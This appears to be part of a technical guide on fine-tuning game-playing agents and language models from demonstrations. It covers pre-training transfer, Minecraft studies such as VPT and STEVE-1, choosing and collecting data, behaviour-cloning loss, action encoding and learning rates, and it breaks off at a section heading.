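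Developers' habits also suggest that pre-trained visual features suit the new task, since freezing badly suited features would be a poor choice. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes a general game agent from ByteDance, reports that its developers trained the image encoder during pre-training and then froze it for the later stage. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) describes an agent that learned from about 150 hours of scripted play in Minecraft and Roblox, also with a frozen image encoder.

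Another explanation is that fine-tuning has only a few things left to change. A simple mathematical model shows how this could work. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a network that learns only a table of d × d numbers. The table consists of d patterns, each with its own strength, and pre-training learns them in order, strongest first. The fine-tuning task uses the same patterns at different strengths. If d is 1,000, the full table has a million entries, but a network that already knows the patterns needs to learn only 1,000 strengths. Any pattern that pre-training did not learn stays at zero throughout fine-tuning.

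This model assumes the shared patterns, so it cannot show that real networks work this way. The Bleeding Edge study offers some indirect support. It later changed the agent's behaviour by training only the small output network and keeping the transformer fixed, which shows that training a few parameters can be enough, at least for choosing between routes the agent has already learned.

Broad data may also teach an agent to recover from mistakes. The pre-trained Bleeding Edge agent recovered at the wall where the agent trained from scratch got stuck, but one anecdote is weak evidence. Loss on held-out demonstrations would not measure this benefit, because the demonstrations do not include situations where the agent needs to recover. To measure it, a researcher could start both agents facing a wall or off the route and count how often each gets back on course.

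Part of the saving probably also comes from learning to use the controls. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment with 120 combinations of data volume, variety of game worlds and model size. Early in continued pre-training, the agents learned interface skills that helped in many worlds. Later training taught them about particular worlds and helped only in those worlds or related ones. More varied data improved transfer to related worlds but did little for distant ones.

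### The test on unseen games

NitroGen, the policy that Magne and colleagues pre-trained on 40,000 hours of internet video, tests more directly how these skills transfer. Most gameplay videos do not record which buttons the player pressed, so the researchers collected videos in which the player had chosen to display a gamepad on screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. A second network read the controls from this display, with 96% accuracy for buttons. Magne and colleagues started with 71,000 hours of video and discarded stretches where the player did little, because the policy had otherwise learned to do nothing too often. They also masked the display so that the policy could not copy the controls from it.

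The policy sees one frame and produces the next 16 actions. The researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch, using equal data and compute, in two games left out of pre-training. Across different amounts of data, the average gain in task completion was 10% in an isometric dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game.

We would expect this difference between the games if similarity matters. Action role-playing games make up about 35% of the hours in NitroGen's data, and the dungeon game's look and rules are less common there. Magne and colleagues also compared types of task in the 3D game, using 30 hours of play for fine-tuning. Pre-training improved combat by 52% and navigation by 25%, but tasks that depended on the game's own mechanics by only 5%. Combat and navigation are similar in many games, whereas an unusual mechanic has to be learned from the game itself. A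 designer could therefore spend most of the recording budget on whatever is specific to the game.

All these figures are relative, so a 52% gain could mean a rise from 25% to 38% or from 50% to 76%. They also do not measure how many hours of play pre-training saved. Estimating that would require finding out how much more data the from-scratch network needed to reach the same score.

The exact percentages may be unreliable for two reasons. The main NitroGen evaluation used only five runs per task, and if the transfer test did the same, chance could explain a good part of the differences between task types. The equal computing budget may also have favoured the pre-trained policy. Hernandez and colleagues found that with a small dataset, a pre-trained network needed two to five times fewer passes through the data than one trained from scratch, so a budget that suits a pre-trained policy could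 stop training from scratch too early.

### Choosing a starting model

A designer who wants an agent for a particular game can start from a model pre-trained on that game, on many games, or on images and text. A model pre-trained on that game has already learned the controls, the maps and the usual ways to play, so the demonstrations only need to show which behaviour the designer wants. The Bleeding Edge agent and VPT, a Minecraft agent, are examples. This option is likely to need the fewest demonstrations, but it requires thousands of hours of recordings.

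A model trained on many games suits a new game that resembles existing ones. In training such a model, a greater variety of games seems to help more than additional hours of the same ones. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, recording each game more than twice helped little, while adding games kept reducing the number of frames the network got wrong. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), a study of robots pre-trained on first-person video of people, reports that performance rose more steeply with hours when the variety of tasks and scenes also grew. This evidence is weaker than it may appear because, at 100 hours, the growing dataset covered 62 tasks and the comparison dataset already covered 2,288, so the first had much more room to improve.

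Training on games can help with tasks outside games, though unevenly. Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, gave a robot model an extra stage of training on 223 hours of play from 20 games before fine-tuning it on robot tasks. The extra stage raised its scores on four sets of tasks by 9.2, 6.8, 2.4 and 0.2 points. Because these gains vary so much, their average would be a poor predictor of the gain on a new set of tasks.

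A vision-language model, by contrast, is pre-trained on images and text. It can recognise a door and interpret an instruction to open it, but its training has seldom involved using a gamepad. *ZETA* describes one way to add this skill, in which the model outputs joystick positions and button states as tokens, as it does words.

Game-TARS trained vision-language models to control games with ordinary keyboard and mouse inputs. With fewer than about 10 billion tokens of training data, these agents did worse than agents that used ready-made screen actions, such as clicking on a named position, which the starting model already handled well. With more data, the general controls became an advantage, because recordings from every game could use the same format. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding image-and-text data and recordings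 of agents doing other computer work raised it to 72%. Each step increased both the amount and the variety of data, so their effects cannot be separated.

More recent vision-language models seem to need much less play. *Game2Player* (2026) describes models trained on play in web games and tested on a benchmark that shares no games or tasks with the training data. Luo and colleagues report that training on 307 hours of play improved a 9-billion-parameter model from 30.0% to 53.1% of the possible progress. Those 307 hours are less than a hundredth of NitroGen's pre-training data, but a direct comparison would be misleading because the tests are different.

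SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, also works through a keyboard and mouse and follows instructions in several 3D worlds. Luo and colleagues contrast the SIMA agents with NitroGen, which takes no language input and reacts only to what is on screen. A starting model that understands language has an advantage if the designer wants to tell the agent what to do during play. Magne and colleagues list Lumine, another agent for open 3D worlds, with SIMA and VPT among agents that learn by behaviour cloning and depend on data that originally came from human demonstrations or reinforcement learning.

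The model that otherwise looks best may be too slow for a game that keeps running while the model computes its next action. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on four game benchmarks fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the games no longer paused for it. The 8-billion-parameter pre-trained policy behind Gamer lost only 4.4 points and scored 29.5.

Training without a pre-trained model can also make sense. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes an agent with 12.6 million parameters that learned the survival game Crafter from random weights. The agent first imitated demonstrations from a much larger model, which brought it to about 9 of the game's 22 achievements per run. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 18.9 after 100 million decisions. Crafter is simple and runs fast enough for a single computer to simulate thousands of copies. Pre-training still helped indirectly, because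 a pre-trained model produced the demonstrations.

No study here trains each kind of starting model on the same demonstrations from the same game, so the choice of model depends on what data exists and how fast the agent must act. A small trial is more informative than comparing published scores.

### When pre-training hurts

Pre-training can hurt performance when task data is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues found that their smallest networks, with about a million parameters, learned Python better from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of it. The pre-trained versions never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data needed to bring a network of that size close to its limit. The researchers call this ossification because the pre-trained weights seem to have become hard to adapt. They did not try to fix it by tuning the training, and they thought larger networks might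 behave differently. A designer with a few hundred demonstrations is very far from having this much data.

Too little pre-training can be a waste as well. *Video2GUI* (2026) describes agents that operate computer screens, pre-trained on zero to 200 billion tokens. They were still improving at 200 billion tokens, but they did not overtake a model trained only on existing open-source data until around 50 billion, so a developer who stopped earlier might have concluded that the pre-training data was useless.

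Very long pre-training can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, from checkpoints at different points in its pre-training. The base model kept improving throughout pre-training. After fine-tuning on instruction data, however, the version with 3 trillion tokens of pre-training scored over 2% worse on several standard tests than the version with 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as a version with half as much pre-training, 1.5 trillion tokens.

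To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to models that had trained longer. At first, extra pre-training improves the model more than the added fragility harms it, but eventually the harm outweighs the improvement.

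The earlier model of patterns and strengths helps explain the damage. Suppose a pattern has strength s in the pre-training task and t in the new one. Learning it in pre-training lowers the pre-training loss by s². Fine-tuning then moves its strength from s to t, which raises that loss by (t − s)². If both strengths are positive and t is more than twice s, the trained model ends up worse at its original task than if it had never learned the pattern. With s = 1 and t = 3, for example, pre-training lowers the loss by 1 and fine-tuning raises it by 4. But a model that never learned the pattern could not have used it for the new task, so stopping pre-training early protects old skills partly by limiting what the model can learn.

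A lower learning rate reduces the damage but sometimes worsens performance on the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each of six fine-tuning tasks, longer pre-training still eventually worsened general text prediction for four of them, but worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for only two.

The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters after 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have trained for long enough. It saw about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B got worse somewhere above 2,000. The result may therefore be weak evidence about large models in general. There is no comparable test for game agents. A designer with several checkpoints can fine-tune both an earlier one and the last, and keep whichever does better.

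Pre-training also leaves habits that demonstrations have to overcome. *Game-TARS* gives the example of an agent that might press the space bar to jump even when the game's instructions say to use the up arrow, because the space bar was the jump key in most of its training games. The agent also tended to press W, the usual key for moving forward, whatever was on the screen. To fix this, the developers randomly changed the keys in the recorded play and stated the new ones in the prompt, which forced the agent to read them. If a fine-tuned policy fails in a new game, it is worth checking whether it chose the right action but pressed the wrong key.

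### A pilot to measure the saving

A designer can measure the saving directly with a few training runs. For anyone deciding whether to collect more data, Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing data to see how performance changes, which takes little compute. With only a few hundred demonstrations, 1% is too little, and subsets of about 10%, 30% and 100% are more practical.

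Suppose there are 300 demonstrations. The designer draws 30, then adds 70 to make 100, then uses all 300, keeping the same mix of starting points and routes each time. The pre-trained model and a network with the same architecture but random initial weights both train on each subset. The designer should search for a good learning rate separately for each network and train each until it stops improving on held-out runs. Otherwise the comparison may favor whichever network the settings suit. Repeating the training two or three times with different random seeds will show how much the results vary.

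The designer then runs every policy in the game from the same set of starting positions and plots its success rate against the number of demonstrations. Suppose the pre-trained model succeeds in 60% of runs with 30 demonstrations, and the from-scratch network needs all 300 to do as well. The total effective data is 300, the effective data transferred is 270, and the multiplier, which is the total effective data divided by the number of real demonstrations, is ten. If the from-scratch network never reaches 60%, the designer knows only that the multiplier is more than ten. Extending the from-scratch network's curve to estimate the multiplier would be unwise, because the curve may level off below 60%.

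The pre-trained model's own curve shows whether more demonstrations are worth recording. If its failure rate falls from 40% to 28% to 20% as the number of demonstrations roughly triples each time, another tripling to about 1,000 might bring it down to 14%. A designer who needs a 5% failure rate would do better to look for a different starting model, or for a gap in the demonstrations, before recording 700 more.

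Detecting a small difference between two policies takes many test runs. With success rates around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 percentage points with 100 runs per policy and about 3.5 with 1,000. It also helps to score common skills, such as navigation, separately from skills specific to the game. NitroGen's results suggest that pre-training could save a lot of data for common skills and almost none for game-specific ones, and a single average would not show which recordings are still needed.

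## Collecting and selecting the demonstrations

If a pilot shows that more demonstrations would help, the designer has to decide where to get them. Designers of game agents usually filter existing logs, pay people to play, or play the game themselves. Developers of language models can reuse public datasets or pay people to write requests and responses. Both groups also get many examples from other programs, such as stronger models or scripts.

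### Logs, paid players and the designer

Filtering logs takes the least effort if the logs already exist. Jelley and colleagues found their 300 Bleeding Edge trajectories this way. But a filter can only use information in the logs, such as the character, the result and the time taken. A program can easily find runs that end at a jumppad, whereas someone would have to watch the recordings to find runs by a considerate teammate.

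Paid players can perform a specific task under the same conditions as the agent. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI paid freelancers $20 an hour to play Minecraft. They first played as they normally would, and later received tasks such as collecting wood or building a house. The published results used roughly 4,500 hours of this play, which cost about $90,000.

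Designers can also record their own play. Jelley and colleagues mention this option but did not test it, and there is little direct evidence about how well it works. The main advantage is that the designer already knows what style the agent should have and does not need to explain it. Recording is also quick for short tasks, since 300 ten-second runs take 50 minutes plus restart time, while 300 ten-minute runs would take 50 hours. One person's recordings will probably be consistent but narrow, so it makes sense to plan the starting points and routes beforehand.

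### Two Minecraft datasets

Baker and colleagues compared cheap, filtered Minecraft video with commissioned gameplay. Players start with nothing and chop trees for logs. They turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, then use the table to make a wooden pickaxe, which lets them mine stone for better tools. The researchers wanted an agent that could do this with an ordinary mouse and keyboard.

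The pre-training data came from a web search for Minecraft videos. Rejecting videos whose descriptions mentioned consoles or multiplayer games left about 270,000 hours. A classifier trained on 8,800 labelled frames then removed clips with logos, webcam pictures or the wrong game mode, leaving about 70,000 hours.

The videos did not include the players' keypresses, so the researchers trained an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than imitation because it doesn't require working out the player's plan. If the view swings left between two frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. After training on 1,962 hours of contractors' play, the network identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly. Further tests suggested that 100 hours, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good.

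The base policy learned to chop trees, but it averaged only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then fine-tuned it separately on two datasets showing the first minutes of a new game. The table gives the gains as multiples of the base policy's rates.

| | Early-game video | House-building |
|---|---|---|
| Source | First five minutes of online videos with phrases such as "new world" or "episode 1" in their descriptions | Contractors with ten minutes to build a basic house |
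| Amount | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours |
| Actions | Estimates from the inverse dynamics model | Actual keypresses and mouse movements |
| Extra cost of recording | None | About $8,000 |
| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times as many | 59 times as many |
| Logs | 4.3 times as many | 7 times as many |
| New skills | None | Making wooden and stone tools |

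Fine-tuning on house-building demonstrations produced much larger gains than fine-tuning on early-game videos, with about a seventh as much gameplay. One likely reason is that the contractors were working towards a goal. Many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, so the recordings repeatedly showed the whole sequence. The early-game videos were already in the pre-training data, so fine-tuning on them only changed their weight.

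The house-building data also had accurate action labels and came from the same version of the game as the tests. The match in appearance may have mattered a good deal. After a few steps of fine-tuning on house-building, the models also became better at predicting other contractor recordings of general play and wood-chopping. Because the two datasets differ in all these ways, the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed.

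If the figure of 213 uses the same baseline of 0.19 tables an hour, the fine-tuned policy made about 40 an hour, seven times as many as the contractors. A player rarely needs that many, so the count shows that the policy had learned to craft tables, but not that it had learned to stop when it had enough.

### How pre-training changed the fine-tuned result

Baker and colleagues also pre-trained policies on between one hour and the full 70,000 hours of gameplay, then fine-tuned each on house-building. With the full dataset, the rates for crafting tables and wooden tools were orders of magnitude higher, and only that policy learned to make stone tools. However, the datasets of up to 1,000 hours were contractor play, while those of 5,000 hours or more were web video. The policy trained on the full dataset also had 500 million parameters, compared with 71 million for the others, so some of its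 improvement may come from the larger network.

A cleaner comparison uses snapshots of the largest policy taken during pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the policy's crafting levelled off about a third of the way through pre-training. But when the researchers fine-tuned the snapshots on house-building, later ones generally did better, and there was no sign that longer pre-training did harm. This is the closest that game research comes to the checkpoint test on OLMo-1B.

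Similarly, the 71-million-parameter policy crafted more than the 500-million-parameter one before fine-tuning, but less after fine-tuning on house-building. A policy's performance before fine-tuning can therefore be a misleading guide to its performance afterwards.

### The better imitator was not the better start

The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes skilled players more than 20. The agent earned a reward for each required item it obtained. The wood and stone items were worth 8 points in total, and the iron ore another 4.

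The agent that started from the base policy reached a reward of about 13. It learned nearly everything up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but never learned to smelt the iron. The agent that started from the policy fine-tuned on early-game video reached 25, nearly double, even though that dataset had added no visible skills before reinforcement learning. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of runs and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 57% and 12% for people given the same goal.

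The score of 13 is for the base policy, not the house-building policy. Baker and colleagues compared the two fine-tuned policies only in preliminary runs, with a different learning rate and a reward that did not favour later items, so those scores cannot be compared with the 25. The house-building policy improved faster at first, but the early-game policy overtook it after about 800,000 episodes. The early-game policy also finished slightly higher and was more likely to smelt iron, so the researchers chose it for the main experiment.

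This reversal is small and rests on one training run for each policy. Fine-tuning on the broader videos may have preserved more behaviours for reinforcement learning to build on. The house-building dataset, which cost $8,000, was clearly better for a designer who plans to stop after imitation, but the free dataset did at least as well when a long stage of reinforcement learning followed.

### Relabelling play with the goals it reached

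VPT could play Minecraft but could not reliably follow instructions. Recording people carrying out thousands of written instructions would be expensive. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) avoided most of this cost by treating whatever a player ended up doing as the goal of the actions that came before it.

Suppose a recording shows a player walking to a hillside and digging up some dirt. A program picks a random moment up to ten seconds ahead, when the player happens to be digging. It labels every action up to that moment with the goal "reach what this clip shows", then repeats the process. The policy learns to predict each action from the frames so far and the current goal. This is still behaviour cloning, and nobody has to work out what the player intended.

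The goal is a clip of 16 frames, less than a second of play. An existing model, MineCLIP, converts clips and written descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar when the clip and the description match. A small extra network converts a written instruction into the numbers for a suitable clip. To train this network, Lifshitz and colleagues labelled 2,000 clips by hand, had a language model write 8,000 more instructions, and searched the recordings for clips that matched them.

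The whole procedure cost only $60 in computing, excluding VPT's pre-training and the recordings. The 54 million frames of play included 39 million from OpenAI's contractors, or about 540 hours. At $20 an hour, a team without these recordings would pay nearly $11,000 to make equivalent ones. The rest came from running VPT agents, with random switches between agents and sudden turns to vary the play more.

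With a suitable instruction, STEVE-1 collected 75 times as much dirt and 4.9 times as much wood as a VPT policy without instructions. It still tended to ignore the goal and play as it had in pre-training. To counter this, the researchers computed each action's score with and without the goal, then exaggerated the difference:

score = (1 + λ) × score with goal − λ × score without goal

With λ = 0, the goal has only its ordinary influence. Values between about 5 and 7 worked best, and the agent collected up to 15 times as much wood as without the adjustment.

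The goals lay at most ten seconds ahead, so longer tasks were difficult. The agent almost never succeeded when told to build a tower, but it succeeded half the time when told first to gather dirt and then to build. Lifshitz and colleagues tried more distant goals, but the agent performed worse, probably because the earlier actions had less to do with the later clip.

The labels can also be too literal. If a goal clip showed a player hitting a block but ended before the block broke, the agent avoided breaking blocks. The researchers fixed this by choosing clips from slightly later in the recording.

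A final clip may not show how the player got there either. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *GROOT* that a picture of a finished house leaves out the building process. Their agent takes a longer reference video as its instruction and learns to carry out the same behaviour in a new place. When human judges compared it with STEVE-1 on 30 Minecraft tasks, its rating corresponded to a win rate of about 70%. It was strongest on tasks where the order of steps mattered, such as digging down three blocks and filling one in, but STEVE-1 was better at crafting. A designer could instruct such an agent with a single recording, without collecting hundreds for training.

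Relabelling makes almost any recording useful, since a failed attempt to find a tree is still a good example of crossing a field. But relabelling treats every outcome as equally worth reaching, so the designer still has to select demonstrations, or collect preferences, to show what the agent should do when it has no instruction.

### Demonstrations from scripts and stronger models

Programs can now produce demonstrations with a known goal and a checked result. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, a coding agent writes small games and a scripted player for each. The script can read the positions of enemies and targets directly from the game, but it has to act through the keyboard and mouse. A separate check tests whether each run completed the task, and only successful runs enter the training data.

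The developers also test the games themselves. The script must succeed in at least 95% of trial runs. Standing still, holding the forward key, and pressing random keys must nearly always fail. Pairs of tasks use the same scene with different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones, to show whether the agent has to read the instruction to succeed. A designer could use similar tests on any set of tasks.

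To compare scripted and human play, the researchers fine-tuned the same model separately on about 8.7 hours of each, covering the same 429 Minecraft tasks. On 136 tasks held out of training, the model trained on scripted play scored 10 to 18 percentage points higher after each pass through the data. On tasks from the training set, it also did better from the second pass onwards than a model trained on all 40.4 hours of available human play, though that model remained better at using menus.

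The human recordings were clips from the VPT contractors, cut to fit events in the game. The contractors were not necessarily trying to do the task named in the label, whereas the script was written to do it. The result is good evidence that purposeful, checked demonstrations are more useful than clips of ordinary play, but it does not show that scripted demonstrations would be more useful than recordings of people doing the same tasks. A script is also little help when the designer wants a human style of play, and it may react to enemies that the policy cannot see.

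The final agent, trained on 150 hours of scripted play, completed 69.6% of tasks on a Minecraft benchmark. STEVE-1 scored 5.0%, and VPT, which had little chance because it takes no instructions, scored 3.5%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a general model with no listed game training, scored 82.7%. VPT and STEVE-1 are now interesting mainly for what they show about data.

Language-model developers have also moved towards generated examples. Jiang and colleagues explain that small models trained only on web text usually cannot reason step by step, so developers have larger models write out the reasoning and then fine-tune the small models on it. Between 2023 and 2025, the studies they surveyed increasingly generated this data with models whose weights can be downloaded instead of commercial services.

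### Instruction data: more examples or better ones

Early instruction datasets were large because developers built them from existing material. Google's Flan turned many collections of language tasks, such as classification and question answering, into requests with answers. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model on Flan's 1.2 million examples and another on their own set of about 13,000 demonstration prompts. Labellers preferred the Flan model in only about 30% of comparisons. Most of OpenAI's customers wanted open-ended writing or help with ideas, which Flan hardly covered.

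In 2023, LIMA's developers fine-tuned their model on just 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of prompts and responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the result could match models trained on more than 50,000 noisy examples. LIMA's developers argued that a model learns almost everything it knows in pre-training, so fine-tuning mainly needs to teach it how to present an answer. The guide recommends varied tasks, correct answers, a mix of short and long responses, and no overlap with the tests.

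"Quality" remained vague, however. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested four simple measures of it. For each measure, they sorted the examples by score and divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens. They then fine-tuned a separate model on each group, using two base models and two datasets, including Flan.

The most reliable measure was the length of the response divided by the length of the prompt. This ratio is higher for a one-line request answered with a full paragraph than for a long passage followed by a single-letter answer. Models trained on the examples with the highest ratios became better at predicting held-out responses. Similarity in meaning between the prompt and response had also looked useful, but much of its apparent value came from overlap with the length ratio.

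A plain explanation is that the model learns mainly from the response, so a million-token dataset with long answers gives it more to learn from than one with long questions. The result shows how to use a fixed training budget, but it does not show whether the answers are true. It was also much weaker when another language model judged the responses, and each experiment used only one random seed. Necula and colleagues warn that filtering by this ratio alone would throw out short answers that are correct and useful.

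A small dataset can still improve a model substantially on a narrow task. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information. Training on a tenth of the data produced a large improvement, and examples beyond the first quarter added little. With that quarter, the model was already competitive with a 35-billion-parameter model.

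Different aims explain why the largest fine-tuning datasets today contain hundreds of billions of tokens despite these findings. A thousand examples may be enough to bring out a conversational manner that the base policy already has. Teaching a model to work through long problems in mathematics or programming probably takes far more, because the base policy has seen little text of that kind. A small dataset is more likely to work if the base policy sometimes shows the wanted behaviour already, so a designer should check for this before setting a target size.

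### How many demonstrations, and in what proportions

A few hundred good runs are a reasonable start for a task lasting a few seconds in a familiar game, since 300 worked well in Bleeding Edge. Longer sequences need more. Training on 420 hours of house-building demonstrations taught the Minecraft policy to make stone tools, though Baker and colleagues did not test whether fewer hours would be enough.

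More data can still help after a learning curve has been flat. STEVE-1's ability to collect wood and dirt barely changed until it had trained on about 60 million frames, then improved rapidly. Its ability to collect seeds improved little after 20 million. If success depends on several steps, each step is worth measuring separately, because progress on the early ones may not yet show in the final result.

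The designer should balance the demonstrations by starting point as well as by outcome. Four spawn points and three jumppads give 12 combinations, so 300 trajectories allow 25 of each. Logs may not contain enough examples of the rare combinations, in which case it is worth paying players or using an hour of the designer's time to record more.

Adding demonstrations of another skill can help or hurt. The scripted-play researchers trained agents on different combinations of combat, dodging and obstacle courses, then tested them on games they had not seen. On a game that required dodging, the agent trained only on dodging scored 0.74. Adding combat data gave a score of 0.81, a difference within the margin of error, but adding obstacle courses reduced the score to 0.43. The agent trained on dodging and obstacle courses had learned to keep moving forward and fell off sooner. Combat data took up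 the same share of training without lowering the score, so the loss came from the content of the obstacle courses rather than the reduced share of dodging data. Designers who mix skills can catch such losses by testing each skill before and after adding the next.

### Idle time, disagreement and recovery

In Baker and colleagues' data, 35% of players' actions were idle, but an early policy trained on them was often idle more than 95% of the time. Removing idle frames increased crafting. The best version removed only runs of three or more idle frames, or pauses of at least 0.15 seconds at 20 frames per second. Magne and colleagues used a coarser rule for NitroGen, keeping a stretch of video only if the player was doing something in at least half of its time steps. This rule kept 55% of the data.

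Deleting every pause would be a mistake in games where the player sometimes has to wait. Instead, one can keep the pauses and give more weight to moments when the player changes what they are pressing. The scripted-play researchers multiplied the loss by five at those moments.

Two good players may also do different things in the same situation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state where half the players move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A policy that chooses each of the four buttons independently will press each one half the time. Each of the two real combinations then has a probability of 1/16, so the policy does what a player did only one time in eight. The rest of the time it does something no player did, such as moving left while attacking. More demonstrations would not have helped, because the fault was in how the policy represented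 actions. Baker and colleagues fixed it by having the policy choose among whole combinations of buttons.

Some disagreements come from the equipment. Magne and colleagues note that players use different joystick sensitivities and button layouts, so the same input can mean different things. NitroGen learned despite this noise, but it was trained on 40,000 hours of play. With a few hundred demonstrations, it is safer to have all players use the same settings.

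Clean demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. When filtering logs, the designer can keep successful runs in which the player recovered from a mistake, not just the fastest ones. New recordings can start in awkward positions, such as facing a wall. *Cortex* describes DAgger as a way to collect data interactively in response to accumulating errors. The policy acts, an expert supplies the right actions for the situations it reaches, and training continues with these examples added. In a game, the designer can do this most simply by taking the controls when the agent gets stuck. Only the designer's actions should then serve as examples, or the agent will also learn to repeat the mistake.

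### One behaviour or several

A designer relying on imitation alone should show only the preferred behaviour. If people will later compare the agent's runs, the demonstrations should include several acceptable ways of doing the task, so that the judges have something to choose between. In Bleeding Edge, this means showing all three jumppads from all four spawn points and leaving out runs in which players wander about. The Minecraft results give some support to keeping the data broad, since early-game videos prepared the model slightly better than house-building data for a long stage of reinforcement learning. They do not justify including bad play for variety, because behaviour the designer would never want takes up training data and later stages then have to remove it.

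## Running the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning repeats one cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The program draws a batch of recorded moments from the demonstrations and runs the policy on the observations. It measures how much probability the policy gave to the actions the players took, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Jelley and colleagues used the same cycle for pre-training and fine-tuning, so the main decisions are how large the adjustments should be, how many to make and which weights to adjust.

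### The behaviour-cloning loss

For one demonstration, the loss is

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …)

Here π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …) is the probability the policy gives to the player's action at step t, given the observations so far, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose a demonstration has three steps and the policy gives the player's actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The product of the probabilities is 0.10, which is the chance that the policy would choose all three actions if it saw the same observations. Taking −log 0.10 also gives 2.30.

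To see what an update does, take the crossroads where 60% of players go straight on, 25% turn left and 15% wander. The base policy has learned these proportions, and the demonstration shows a left turn. The network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the action's probability, minus one for the demonstrated action. Moving the scores against the slope, with a step size of 1, gives:

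| Action | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.33 |
| Left | 0.25 | +0.75 | 0.54 |
| Wander | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

The loss falls from 1.39 to 0.62. A real update changes the network's weights, which usually moves the scores much less. The same weights also affect what the policy does everywhere else, so learning to turn left here can disturb its behaviour in a fight on the other side of the map.

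### Encoding the actions

For language models, the loss normally covers only the tokens of the response, though the network still reads the request. If the loss also covered the request, then with a 200-token request and a ten-token answer, most of the training would go into imitating how users write requests.

A gamepad policy has to predict several inputs at once. In Bleeding Edge, it predicted 12 buttons and four joystick axes, each axis divided into 11 buckets, and the loss covered all 16 predictions. If the loss is the sum of the 16 terms, a policy that gives every option equal probability has a loss of 12 × log 2 + 4 × log 11, or about 17.9 per step. A pre-trained policy should start far below this. If it doesn't, the buttons may be numbered differently in the recordings and the policy.

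Dividing joystick positions into buckets loses some precision, but it lets the policy assign probability to several distinct actions. If half the players steer hard left around a rock and half steer hard right, the policy can put half its probability in each outer bucket. A network trained to predict a single joystick position by minimizing squared error would learn the average and steer into the rock.

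Flow matching can represent such choices without buckets. Magne and colleagues used it in NitroGen to produce 16 actions at a time. During training, the program mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ε, in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − t) × ε + t × a

The network receives the image, x and t, and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared error of this prediction. For example, if the joystick was at 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, then x is −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. A prediction of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.04. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and takes 16 small steps in the directions it predicts.

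Producing actions in chunks made NitroGen's play more consistent over time. But a policy that carries out a whole chunk before its next observation will react late to anything unexpected. Flow matching does not directly give the probability of an action, which REINFORCE needs, so dividing actions into buckets may be simpler if reinforcement learning comes next.

### Learning rate

A high learning rate can damage what the policy learned in pre-training, while a very low one may leave the policy almost unchanged. The Bleeding Edge fine-tuning used a hundredth of the pre-training rate and warmed up over the first 200 updates.

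The best evidence on suitable learning rates comes from language models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) describe about 1,000 training runs at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, using nine models and four customer datasets. When they updated all the weights, the best learning rate was about 0.00003 for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

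The learning rate with the best task score may be a poor choice, because it can weaken the model's older skills. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, then tested the new skill and a set of older ones. A lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new skill by only 1.03 percentage points and kept the score on the older skills 9.27 points higher.

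Lower learning rates seem to reduce forgetting, and not just because the model learns less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four models with a billion parameters each, higher rates left the models worse at other tasks even when training reached the same fine-tuning loss. Lower rates do make training slower. In experiments with very small models, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that halving an already low rate roughly doubles the number of updates needed to reach a given loss. With a few hundred demonstrations, the extra time is usually manageable.

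### Passes over the data

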